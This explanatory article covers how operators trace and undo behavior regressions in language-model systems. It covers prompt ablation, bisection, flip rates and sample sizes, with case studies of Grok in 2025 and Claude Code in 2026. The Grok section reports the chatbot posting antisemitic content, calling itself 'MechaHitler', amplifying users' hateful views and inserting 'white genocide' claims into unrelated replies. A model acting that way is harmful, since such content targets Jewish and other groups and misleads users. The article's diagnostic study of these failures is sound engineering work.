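# Tracing and undoing behavior changes in prompts, agent code, model checkpoints and LoRA adapters

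## What can be changed in a language-model system, and what it means to trace and undo a change

A deployed language-model system consists of a trained model and the text and software around it. Operators change such systems constantly by rewording instructions, editing code, swapping in a newer model or attaching a small add-on to the existing one. Any of these edits can produce a *behavior change*, a measurable shift in how the system responds to the same inputs. An unwanted behavior change is a *regression*. To fix a regression, operators need to find the edit that caused it and undo that edit, preferably without disturbing anything else. How hard this is depends heavily on which part of the system they changed.

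### The parts of a deployed system

The *system prompt* is the easiest part to read. It is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the operator places before every conversation. An agent is a system that carries out tasks in many steps using tools. Its system prompt is part of a larger *harness*, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including prompts, tools, settings, memory and control code. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes the harness as the program that determines what the model sees, which tools it can call and when the work continues.

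The model itself is a long list of numbers called weights. A *checkpoint* is a copy of all the weights saved at one point in training. Developers make new checkpoints of an existing model mainly through *post-training*, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A *LoRA adapter* is a small set of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the model's own weights, and that they can later attach or remove. *Merging* adds the adapter's weights into the base model's weights, so the adapter is no longer a separate part.

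The serving software beneath all this can also change behavior. It sends each request to a machine, computes the model's output probabilities and picks the next token (a word or piece of a word). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs at this level that made answers from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes excluded the most probable token. Customers who rent a model over the internet can't control this layer. For example, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept the agent versions and model names constant in their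 experiments, but could not do the same for the build, load or routing behind the hosted models.

### Diffs of text and diffs of weights

Programmers keep text under version control, usually with Git. A *commit* saves a set of edits as one step in the history, with an author, a date and a message. A *diff* lists the lines that differ between two versions. A *revert* undoes an earlier commit by removing the lines it added and restoring the lines it deleted, while leaving later commits in place. If a later commit has edited the same lines, the two conflict and someone has to resolve the conflict by hand.

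Prompts and harness code are text, so all of this works for them. However, a diff shows what changed but not why. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes from 243 public repositories and found that commit messages documented only 21.9% of them. Some of those messages were as brief as "Tweak prompts". A *change manifest* is a stricter version of the commit message, attached to an edit to record its reason and predicted effects.

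Subtracting one checkpoint from another is as exact as a text diff, but the result is a list of numbers rather than readable lines. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. The diff can still be large because the models are large. In the 70-billion-weight version of the open model Tulu 3, about 3.4 billion weights changed even though 95.2% stayed the same. The changes were spread fairly evenly across nearly every matrix in the models studied. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

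The number of weights that training changes depends on how a change is defined. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *What Broke & Why* (2026) instead counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its block. By that rule, reinforcement learning had changed no weights, either in a fully trained model or in one with a LoRA adapter. Because the size of the numerical change is a poor guide to behavior, researchers have turned to *model diffing*, which compares the internals of two checkpoints to find what training changed.

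Undoing a checkpoint change is easy by comparison. The operator loads the old file, which restores every weight to its old value. But this also discards everything else that training did between the two checkpoints, including any improvements.

### Attribution, rollback and side effects

*Attribution* means showing which specific change caused a behavior change. Timing can suggest a cause, but an operator may deploy several changes in the same week. *Ablation*, in which an engineer removes one part, such as a line of a prompt, and measures what changes, gives better evidence. For a long history, the engineer can use *bisection*, which means testing the middle version, discarding the half that cannot contain the first bad version, and repeating. This takes six tests for 64 candidate versions, but one wrong test result leads the engineer to search the wrong half. Both methods get harder when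 two changes have an *interaction effect*, a part of their joint effect that neither produces alone.

*Rollback* returns a system, or one part of it, to an earlier version. A *side effect* is any behavior other than the target that changes when someone makes or undoes a change. A bug at Anthropic shows how undoing a change can have a side effect. In December 2024 the company's engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. This exposed users to a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which the workaround had been hiding. Anthropic rolled the August change back for the model Haiku 3.5, where it had observed the problem, and later for Opus 3. It also rolled the change back for Sonnet 4, although its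 engineers never reproduced the bug on that model and so had not attributed any problem there to the change.

Four questions make cases like this comparable, whichever part of the system changed:

- How small was the unit of change?
- How did the investigators find the cause?
- What did the undo restore?
- What else moved?

The unit of change limits how precisely an engineer can trace a behavior change and undo it. An engineer can remove one line of a prompt and keep the rest, but has to restore a checkpoint as a whole.

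### Detecting a change in random outputs

Someone has to notice a change before it can be traced or undone, and this is harder than it sounds. The first of Anthropic's bugs dates from August 5, 2025, but the early complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback, and the company didn't start investigating until late August. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its engineers also had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular deployments.

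A more general obstacle is that identical systems give different outputs. The serving software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software should always take the most probable token, but outputs still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this happens because a server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The resulting small differences in rounding are enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

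In an agent, one different token early on can lead to a different solution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread. An operator who runs a benchmark once before an edit and once after it could therefore see a three-point fall even if the edit had no effect. A null test guards against this mistake by comparing two samples from the same version to measure how large a difference chance alone produces. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this test a standard part of its method.

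Another approach is to monitor token probabilities instead of answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 hosted model endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. The method flagged a change when the probabilities for a single token shifted far beyond an endpoint's usual variation. The results suggested that undisclosed changes are pervasive, but there was no independent record of what the providers had done. Detecting a change this way also does not identify the cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, a new system prompt, further reinforcement learning and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) among the possible causes, and some of these may not make any answer worse.

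### What an average hides

An average score can also stay the same while many individual answers change. A *negative flip* is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong; a *positive flip* is the reverse. Published negative-flip rates use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by all items, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the items the old model got right. If the old model scored 80% and 5% of all items flipped from right to wrong, the first method gives 5% and the second 6.25%. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in model updates with smaller gains, so a nearly unchanged average is poor evidence that few answers changed.

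Changing only the prompt can also turn right answers wrong while overall accuracy barely moves. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) used GPT-5 to rewrite the prompts of two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, in up to three rounds, then compared the first and final prompts item by item on test questions that GPT-5 had not seen. For one legal task, the instruction grew from a single sentence asking whether a statement was hearsay to a six-step procedure. Accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on the validation questions, which had also guided the rewriting. On the 49 test questions, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 35 right answers to 36, with seven answers becoming right and six becoming wrong.

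| Test | Model | Items | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| General knowledge, six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| Instruction following | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| Privacy | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

In five of their nine combinations of test and model, the number of flips was at least five times the net change. But the privacy prompt, in the last row of the table, gained ten items and lost none, so its number of flips equaled its net change.

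Some of these flips may be noise. When Mitra and Mahmud reran one unchanged prompt on the instruction-following test with GPT-4o-mini, one of 42 outcomes changed. With an edited prompt on the same test and model, ten changed. This suggests that the edits were the main cause, but there was only one rerun, and the two comparisons started from different prompts. The test sets are also small, and each optimization ran with only one random seed.

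In a further experiment, GPT-5 received a list of the questions its previous edit had flipped. Flips among the 25 questions it was working from then fell from an average of 5.2 per round to 3.1. Test accuracy dropped by more than five points with or without this information, so fewer flips did not mean a better prompt.

### How many tasks it takes to see a three-point fall

Suppose an assistant completes 80% of its tasks, and its operator wants to know whether a new prompt has lowered this to 77%. The operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. This second figure is the *power* of the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks, which for one attempt per task reduces to

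n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, 0.03, and V is the variance of the difference in scores. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power.

If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, V is the sum of the two versions' score variances. A yes-or-no score with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), so V = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.3371. The formula then gives about 2,900 tasks for each version.

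Now suppose both versions attempt the same tasks, and 10% of the outcomes flip. A net loss of three points means that 6.5% of tasks go from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. Each task contributes a difference of −1, 0 or +1, and V falls to 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991. The operator now needs about 864 tasks, or 870 using the formula for McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. In a sample of 870, the operator can expect around 57 negative flips and 30 positive ones. Only those 87 tasks affect the test result, because the other 783 have the same outcome under both versions.

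Pairing requires no extra work, but how far it reduces the number of tasks needed depends on how many outcomes differ between the two prompts. If successes under the two prompts were unrelated, about 34% of outcomes would differ and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks. Mitra and Mahmud observed that 26.5% of outcomes differed for GPT-4.1 Mini on the hearsay test. At that rate, the operator would need about 2,300 tasks, and the test has only 49.

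Some of the flips come from random sampling rather than from the new prompt. Running every task several times under both prompts and averaging the results reduces this noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce it, since that changes the behavior under study. Treating similar tasks as independent can also make the standard error too small, by a factor of three on one reading benchmark with many questions per passage.

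Testing many possible causes of a regression increases the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests of harmless edits, each with a 5% false-alarm risk, have about a 40% chance of wrongly identifying at least one edit as a cause. Statistical corrections exist for this, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies them across every comparison the user runs.

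## Grok, July 2025: offensive replies traced to three lines of instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users of X can mention @grok in a post and get a public reply. In July 2025 many of these replies turned antisemitic. xAI traced the change to three lines of old instructions that a code update had added to the prompt.

### Sixteen hours

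xAI updated code upstream of the @grok bot at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7. By the next morning, its staff had noticed undesired replies. Grok was praising Hitler, posting stereotypes about Jewish surnames and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also describes users prompting it to write violent rape narratives. xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM on July 8, about 16 hours after the update.

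Musk's first explanation, on July 9, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI's own account came in the night of July 11 to 12. As Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said the update had brought back "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones it had retired. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the full statement, lists eleven of them. Most look harmless. One told Grok to reply in the language of the post, and another told it not to promise users any action. xAI said that "multiple ablations and experiments" had singled out three:

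- Grok should be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce views that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. xAI attributed a separate effect only to the tone instruction, which it said led Grok to prioritize matching the earlier posts over refusing an unsavory request. It attributed the other effects to the three lines together, so what each line did alone is unclear.

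xAI then deleted all eleven lines and reran the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies.

### How line ablation works

To ablate a prompt line by line, an engineer needs a fixed set of test inputs and a rule for deciding which replies are bad. The engineer runs the full prompt on every input and counts the bad replies, then deletes one line, reruns the inputs with the same model and settings, and compares the counts. The engineer restores that line before deleting the next. Testing eleven lines takes twelve runs of the test set, or more if the engineer repeats each run to average out randomness. Anthropic later used this method on a prompt for its coding agent, Claude Code.

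If the engineer tests only posts that drew a bad reply during the incident, those posts will produce fewer bad replies the second time even if nothing has changed, because some of the original replies were bad by chance. The right baseline is therefore a fresh run of the full prompt on the same posts, not the replies from the incident.

Lines can also hide each other's effects. The table gives the number of bad replies to 100 test posts in two invented cases, ignoring random variation. In both cases, the prompt has eleven suspect lines, but only A and B affect the replies.

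| Version of the prompt | Either line is enough | Both lines are needed |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven lines | 40 | 40 |
| Without A | 40 | 0 |
| Without B | 40 | 0 |
| Without A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A alone, without the other ten | 40 | 0 |
| B alone, without the other ten | 40 | 0 |

If either line is enough to cause the bad replies, removing one at a time finds neither, because the other still produces all 40. If both are needed, removing either one stops the bad replies, so the engineer finds both lines but may wrongly conclude that each causes the problem by itself. Adding lines one at a time to a clean prompt finds both lines when either is enough, but misses both when they only work together.

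Testing groups of lines solves this. The engineer splits the eleven lines into two groups and tests each separately. If a group produces bad replies on its own, it contains a cause, and the engineer can keep halving it. If neither group does but the full set does, the cause is a combination of lines from both groups. The engineer then halves one group while keeping the other whole, then does the reverse. If only two lines are at fault, this takes about ten runs, compared with 55 for testing every pair.

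xAI did not say whether it had tested lines singly or in groups.

### Two earlier edits and the public repository

Outsiders could already read part of Grok's prompt in July, partly because of earlier problems. In February 2025, X users found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. Users could find the cause without an experiment because xAI let them see the prompt and the instruction described the behavior.

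The second edit came on May 14, at about 3:15 AM. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. These replies stopped within a few hours. xAI said the prompt change was unauthorized and an employee had circumvented code review, but it did not disclose the wording. Grok gave users a version of the instruction, which *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* treats as unreliable because language models often make things up. xAI also blamed the May edit for a later reply in which Grok questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered.

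After the May incident, xAI added checks to its review process, planned constant monitoring and decided to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and its version history.

### The visible edit and the hidden one

In July, that public history led many people to a different edit. Over the weekend before the incident, xAI had added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Another new line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. On the morning of July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who attributed Grok's political shift to this edit. Michigan Public also connected the antisemitic replies to it. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on July 8, which made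 the explanation more plausible.

xAI's statement named different text. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison, an independent AI researcher, pointed out that the line about offending people does not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Two days earlier Willison had himself guessed that the visible edit was the root of the problem, and he then corrected his post. If old code appended the eleven lines while assembling the prompt, a diff of the published file could not have shown them. Willison also criticized xAI for updating the repository by hand and recommended automatic updates with each deployment. Even those could miss text that other code adds later. A log of the final prompt sent to the model would include it.

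Nobody outside xAI can properly check the attribution, because the company published no test posts, counts of bad replies or number of repetitions. Some indirect evidence supports it. The blogger thezvi noted in *No, Grok, No* that, by all reports, only the public bot had changed, while Grok's private chat behaved normally. xAI also said the fault had not affected its other services. This fits a problem in the bot's own instructions, though the bot and the private chat may have differed in other ways too.

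Grok repeated an antisemitic trope before the code update of July 7, so the update cannot have caused that reply. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* cites a report from Sunday, July 6, about an exchange in which a user asked whether a particular group was behind subversive themes in Hollywood films, and Grok pointed to "Jewish executives". Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) dates an earlier reply in the exchange to Saturday. In June, according to eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. The Hollywood reply is weak evidence because it is a single answer to a leading question, but it suggests that the eleven lines made an existing tendency worse.

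Some observers doubted that a prompt edit alone could have caused the replies. Before xAI published its account, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that he thought a change in training was more likely. Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, argued that a small change to the system prompt cannot make other companies' models racist. Thezvi was confident that adding the visible line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar. He also relayed a report that a larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings about X posts and search results.

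These objections are compatible with xAI's finding. Line ablation keeps the model fixed, so it shows which instructions triggered the behavior in that model, but not why the model responded to them so readily. To measure how much training contributed, xAI would have had to test the same eleven lines on a differently trained model, and it reported no such test.

The recovery doesn't show what caused the replies either, because xAI changed several things within days. It removed the visible line, deleted the hidden ones, restructured the system and said it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posted. On July 15 it restored a prompt that permitted "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. That article mentions no second wave of antisemitic replies, but this is only weak evidence that the visible line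 wasn't enough to cause them, since the other fixes were in place by then.

### What the published history could show

The New York Times used the published prompts for a different test. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, through xAI's API, each time with a system prompt from a different date. One question, reported by The Decoder, was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it named the left.

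FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a Times passage reporting that by July 11 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. If xAI wanted a general shift to the right, the shift to the left was a side effect. A business version of Grok without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts caused much of the slant. But the reporters could replay only what xAI had published, so their method would have missed the eleven lines.

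What people had written about the incident was still online after xAI deleted those lines. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. On July 15 xAI said it had changed the prompt to prevent this. Willison found the edit on GitHub, where xAI had added an instruction not to trust third-party sources about the model's own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction. Outsiders could see both the exact change and the company's reason for it.

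### Unrecorded reasons and unexpected effects

Most developers document their changes less thoroughly. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that commit messages documented only about a fifth of prompt changes. Developers mainly added to prompts or modified them, usually while building new features, and some of these edits introduced logical inconsistencies. Without recorded reasons, a later engineer has little basis for deciding whether an old line is safe to delete or restore.

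Even sensible-looking additions to a prompt can make a model perform worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small open models on three tasks, with 30 cases each. The models had to extract data into JSON, a strict format; answer questions from supplied documents and cite them; and follow exact instructions, such as those on length. Commey compared a plain baseline prompt with four expanded versions. One added generic rules to the user's message, and another added general guidance written not to conflict with the task. The table shows how many cases passed every check.

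| Model | Task | Baseline | Generic rules | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Extraction | 4 | 22 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Document questions | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 20 | 17 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | Extraction | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Document questions | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | Instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |

The generic rules raised Qwen's passes on extraction from 4 to 22 but cut its passes on document questions from 26 to 9. An operator who tested only extraction would have deployed them. With the same rules, Llama's passes on document questions rose from 19 to 22, a difference small enough to be chance. Both models still scored lower on document questions with the guidance written to avoid conflicts.

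The document checks looked for citation markers and expected words, so Qwen's 17 lost passes are not necessarily 17 false answers. Commey ran each case once, built many of the cases from templates and wrote both the prompts and the tests. He also added the generic rules as a block, so the results don't show which rules caused the losses. Finding out would require ablating them line by line or in groups, as xAI needed to do with its eleven instructions.

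## Claude Code, March to April 2026: three separate changes outside the model

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer gives it a task, and it reads files, runs commands and edits code until the task is done. In March and April 2026 many developers complained that it had become worse. Their complaints were vague and built up over weeks, whereas xAI had been looking for the cause of one sudden failure. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, which also affected the company's Agent SDK and its Cowork product. None of the changes altered the model's weights, and they did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API.

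### A lower default for reasoning effort

Claude can reason in text before it acts, and a setting called effort controls how much. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's usage limit. Anthropic set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February. Users then reported that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. On March 4 Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the program.

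This change needed little tracing, because Anthropic had announced it and had expected a small loss based on its own tests. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, with a startup notice and an on-screen selector, but most users stayed on medium. It reversed the decision on April 7.

The release notes show that the reversal did not reach everyone at once. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a change in the default from high to medium effort for Max and Team subscribers on March 4. On April 7, it lists a return to high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for those who use an API key or a cloud provider, but it doesn't mention Max. Pro and Max subscribers got the high default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 only in the version after the April 20 release (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*). If these notes are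 complete, a Max subscriber who never changed the setting stayed on medium effort for at least 13 days after the official date of the revert.

Because Claude Code sends the effort setting with every request, Anthropic could also rule this cause out for a particular user. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) told one user that all of their requests had specified high effort. He had read five of the user's transcripts and found that Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment company's API. He suspected adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason at each turn, and suggested switching it off while his team investigated. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so its three changes may not explain every complaint.

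### Reasoning that disappeared on every turn

Each time a developer sends a message, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation again. To avoid recomputing it, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy in a prompt cache, but they delete this copy after a period of inactivity. When a developer returns after an hour, the servers therefore have to process the whole conversation again, which counts toward the developer's usage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme case from Cherny, in which a session holds 900,000 tokens and the next message uses a significant share of the user's limit.

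On March 26 Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. When a developer returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to drop Claude's old reasoning from the conversation once, then keep reasoning from later turns as usual.

Instead, the program kept dropping Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, because each request set the API to keep only the most recent block. For example, Claude might decide to leave a function alone because another program depends on it. Two turns later, the conversation would still contain Claude's edits and commands but not that reason, so Claude might change the function after all. A message sent while Claude was using a tool counted as a new turn, so Claude could even lose the reasoning behind the step it was carrying out.

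Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug also altered the conversation at every turn by removing reasoning, so the cached copy no longer matched and the servers had to process more of the text again. As a result, the change probably used more tokens, although it was meant to save them. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

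The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause once it began looking. It fixed the code on April 10 in version 2.1.101, but did not say whether sessions still lose their old reasoning once after an idle hour. The release notes for that version don't mention this fix, but they list one for a different bug, which made large sessions lose part of the conversation when a developer resumed them. An outsider who saw resumed sessions improve that day could not have known which fix was responsible.

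Anthropic later ran its automated review tool on the faulty code changes. The tool found the bug when using Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which changes were faulty and did not report how often the tool flags harmless ones.

### The length limit in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this makes it better at hard problems, but it also uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, the company added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to at most 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal tests and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

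During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, as described for Grok, and tested the results on a broader set of evaluations. The length limit caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit in the April 20 release.

The new model and the new line reached users on the same day, so either could have caused any decline in answers after April 16. But Opus 4.6, whose weights had not changed, also did worse with the line than without it, and the training of Opus 4.7 could not have caused that drop. If only Opus 4.7 had done worse, the engineers would have had to consider whether the new model reacted badly to an instruction that was harmless with other models. The drop in both models also makes a chance result less likely, though the two results are not fully independent if both models attempted the same tasks.

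Anthropic did not say how many tasks the evaluation contained or whether the 3% drop was relative or in percentage points. Its earlier tests may have had too few tasks to show such a drop, or the wrong kind. According to the postmortem, the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might have done less harm in a different prompt.

InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found verbosity instructions still in the prompt after the revert, and improved Claude's output with a script that counteracted them. InfoQ treats this improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because the script targeted five kinds of failure at once. The instructions the user quoted, such as "short and concise", also differ from the line Anthropic said it had removed. Anthropic may have removed only that line and left older requests for brevity in place.

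### Why the search took weeks

Anthropic had every change in version control, so it could list its edits, but it still had to connect them to complaints from people using different versions, plans and models. The table uses the postmortem and release notes to trace the changes for two subscribers who use Opus 4.6, install each update on the day it appears and never change the default effort. The caching bug affected them only in sessions they had left idle for an hour.

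| Dates | Team subscriber | Max subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Medium effort | Medium effort |
| March 26–April 6 | Medium effort, caching bug | Medium effort, caching bug |
| April 7–9 | Caching bug | Medium effort, caching bug |
| April 10–15 | None of the three | Medium effort |
| April 16–19 | Length limit | Medium effort, length limit |

A Team subscriber could therefore have seen Claude Code recover in the second week of April and then get worse again, while a Max subscriber saw no full recovery. A developer who always started new sessions would never have encountered the caching bug. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

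Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug harder to reproduce. One was an internal-only test of message queuing on Anthropic's servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers usually did not see it even when they tested a public build.

Some developers routinely left sessions idle for an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A test suite of short, fresh sessions would have missed much of his normal work.

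Outsiders had plenty of data but could not change one thing at a time. Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, it showed Claude increasingly editing code before researching it. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik, links the decline to the rollout of a feature that hid Claude's reasoning from users, because the dates coincided. Cherny, again posting as bcherny, replied that the feature changed only the display and did not affect how much the model reasoned. The audit's baseline was also incomplete because most of the detailed January logs were gone. The audit may well have measured a real decline, but matching dates could not show which of several changes had caused it.

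### Bisection, noise and overlapping faults

Version history allows a more systematic search. Suppose release 0 works and release 64 doesn't, so any of the 64 releases after release 0 could have introduced the fault. An engineer can use bisection, starting with a test of release 32. If it fails, the fault arrived in releases 1 to 32, and if it passes, in releases 33 to 64. Each further test halves the remaining candidates, so the search takes six tests. Claude Code's changelog lists 37 releases from version 2.1.68, on March 4, to version 2.1.114, on April 18. Searching those would also take at most six tests.

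This works only if every test result is correct. If each result has a 90% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are correct is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 94%.

Detecting a small fall in quality reliably takes many tasks. In the earlier example, an operator needed about 870 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%. Suppose three of the six releases the engineer tests contain the fault. Even if every good release passes, the chance that all six verdicts are correct is 0.8³, or 51%. Raising the power of each test to 95% increases that chance to 86%, but requires about 1,430 tasks per release.

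Programmers had this problem before language models, because some ordinary software tests pass and fail at random. *bayesian bisection* (davecturner, 2024) considers a fault that appears only rarely, so a bad version can pass but a good version never fails. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) deals with the reverse case at Google, where a good version sometimes fails but a bad version never passes. An evaluation of a coding agent can make both errors, failing a good version or passing a bad one.

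Henderson and colleagues found that repeating each test makes the search more accurate at first, but the accuracy levels off while the amount of testing keeps growing. Their alternative keeps a probability for every suspect version and updates it after each result using Bayes' rule. It then tests near the point where the cumulative probability reaches one half.

For example, suppose the fault arrived in one of four releases or in none of them, and each of these five possibilities starts at 20%. A good release fails 10% of the time. If release 2 fails, the probability that the fault arrived in release 1 rises to 43.5%, as does the probability for release 2. The other three possibilities fall to about 4.3% each, whereas ordinary bisection would have discarded them. If release 2 then passes when the engineer reruns it, the fault cannot have arrived in release 1 or 2, and the other three possibilities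 rise to a third each, which corrects the misleading first result. To use this method on a coding agent, an engineer would also have to allow for bad releases that pass.

Henderson and colleagues found the method more accurate than bisection on more than 13,000 broken tests at Google. *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding* (Johnston and Nickell, 2021) had already proposed a Bayesian search as a way to use less computation than retrying the test at every version.

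Repeating a test does not help if the test never creates the conditions for the fault. V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, has a bisection tool that first works out how many repeats it needs. V8's *Flake bisect* warns that this step can fail for extremely rare faults and for those that appear only when other tests run at the same time. Likewise, an evaluation that never left a session idle would have missed the caching bug and passed every release. Reinstalling an old version of Claude Code would not have reversed the experiment on Anthropic's servers.

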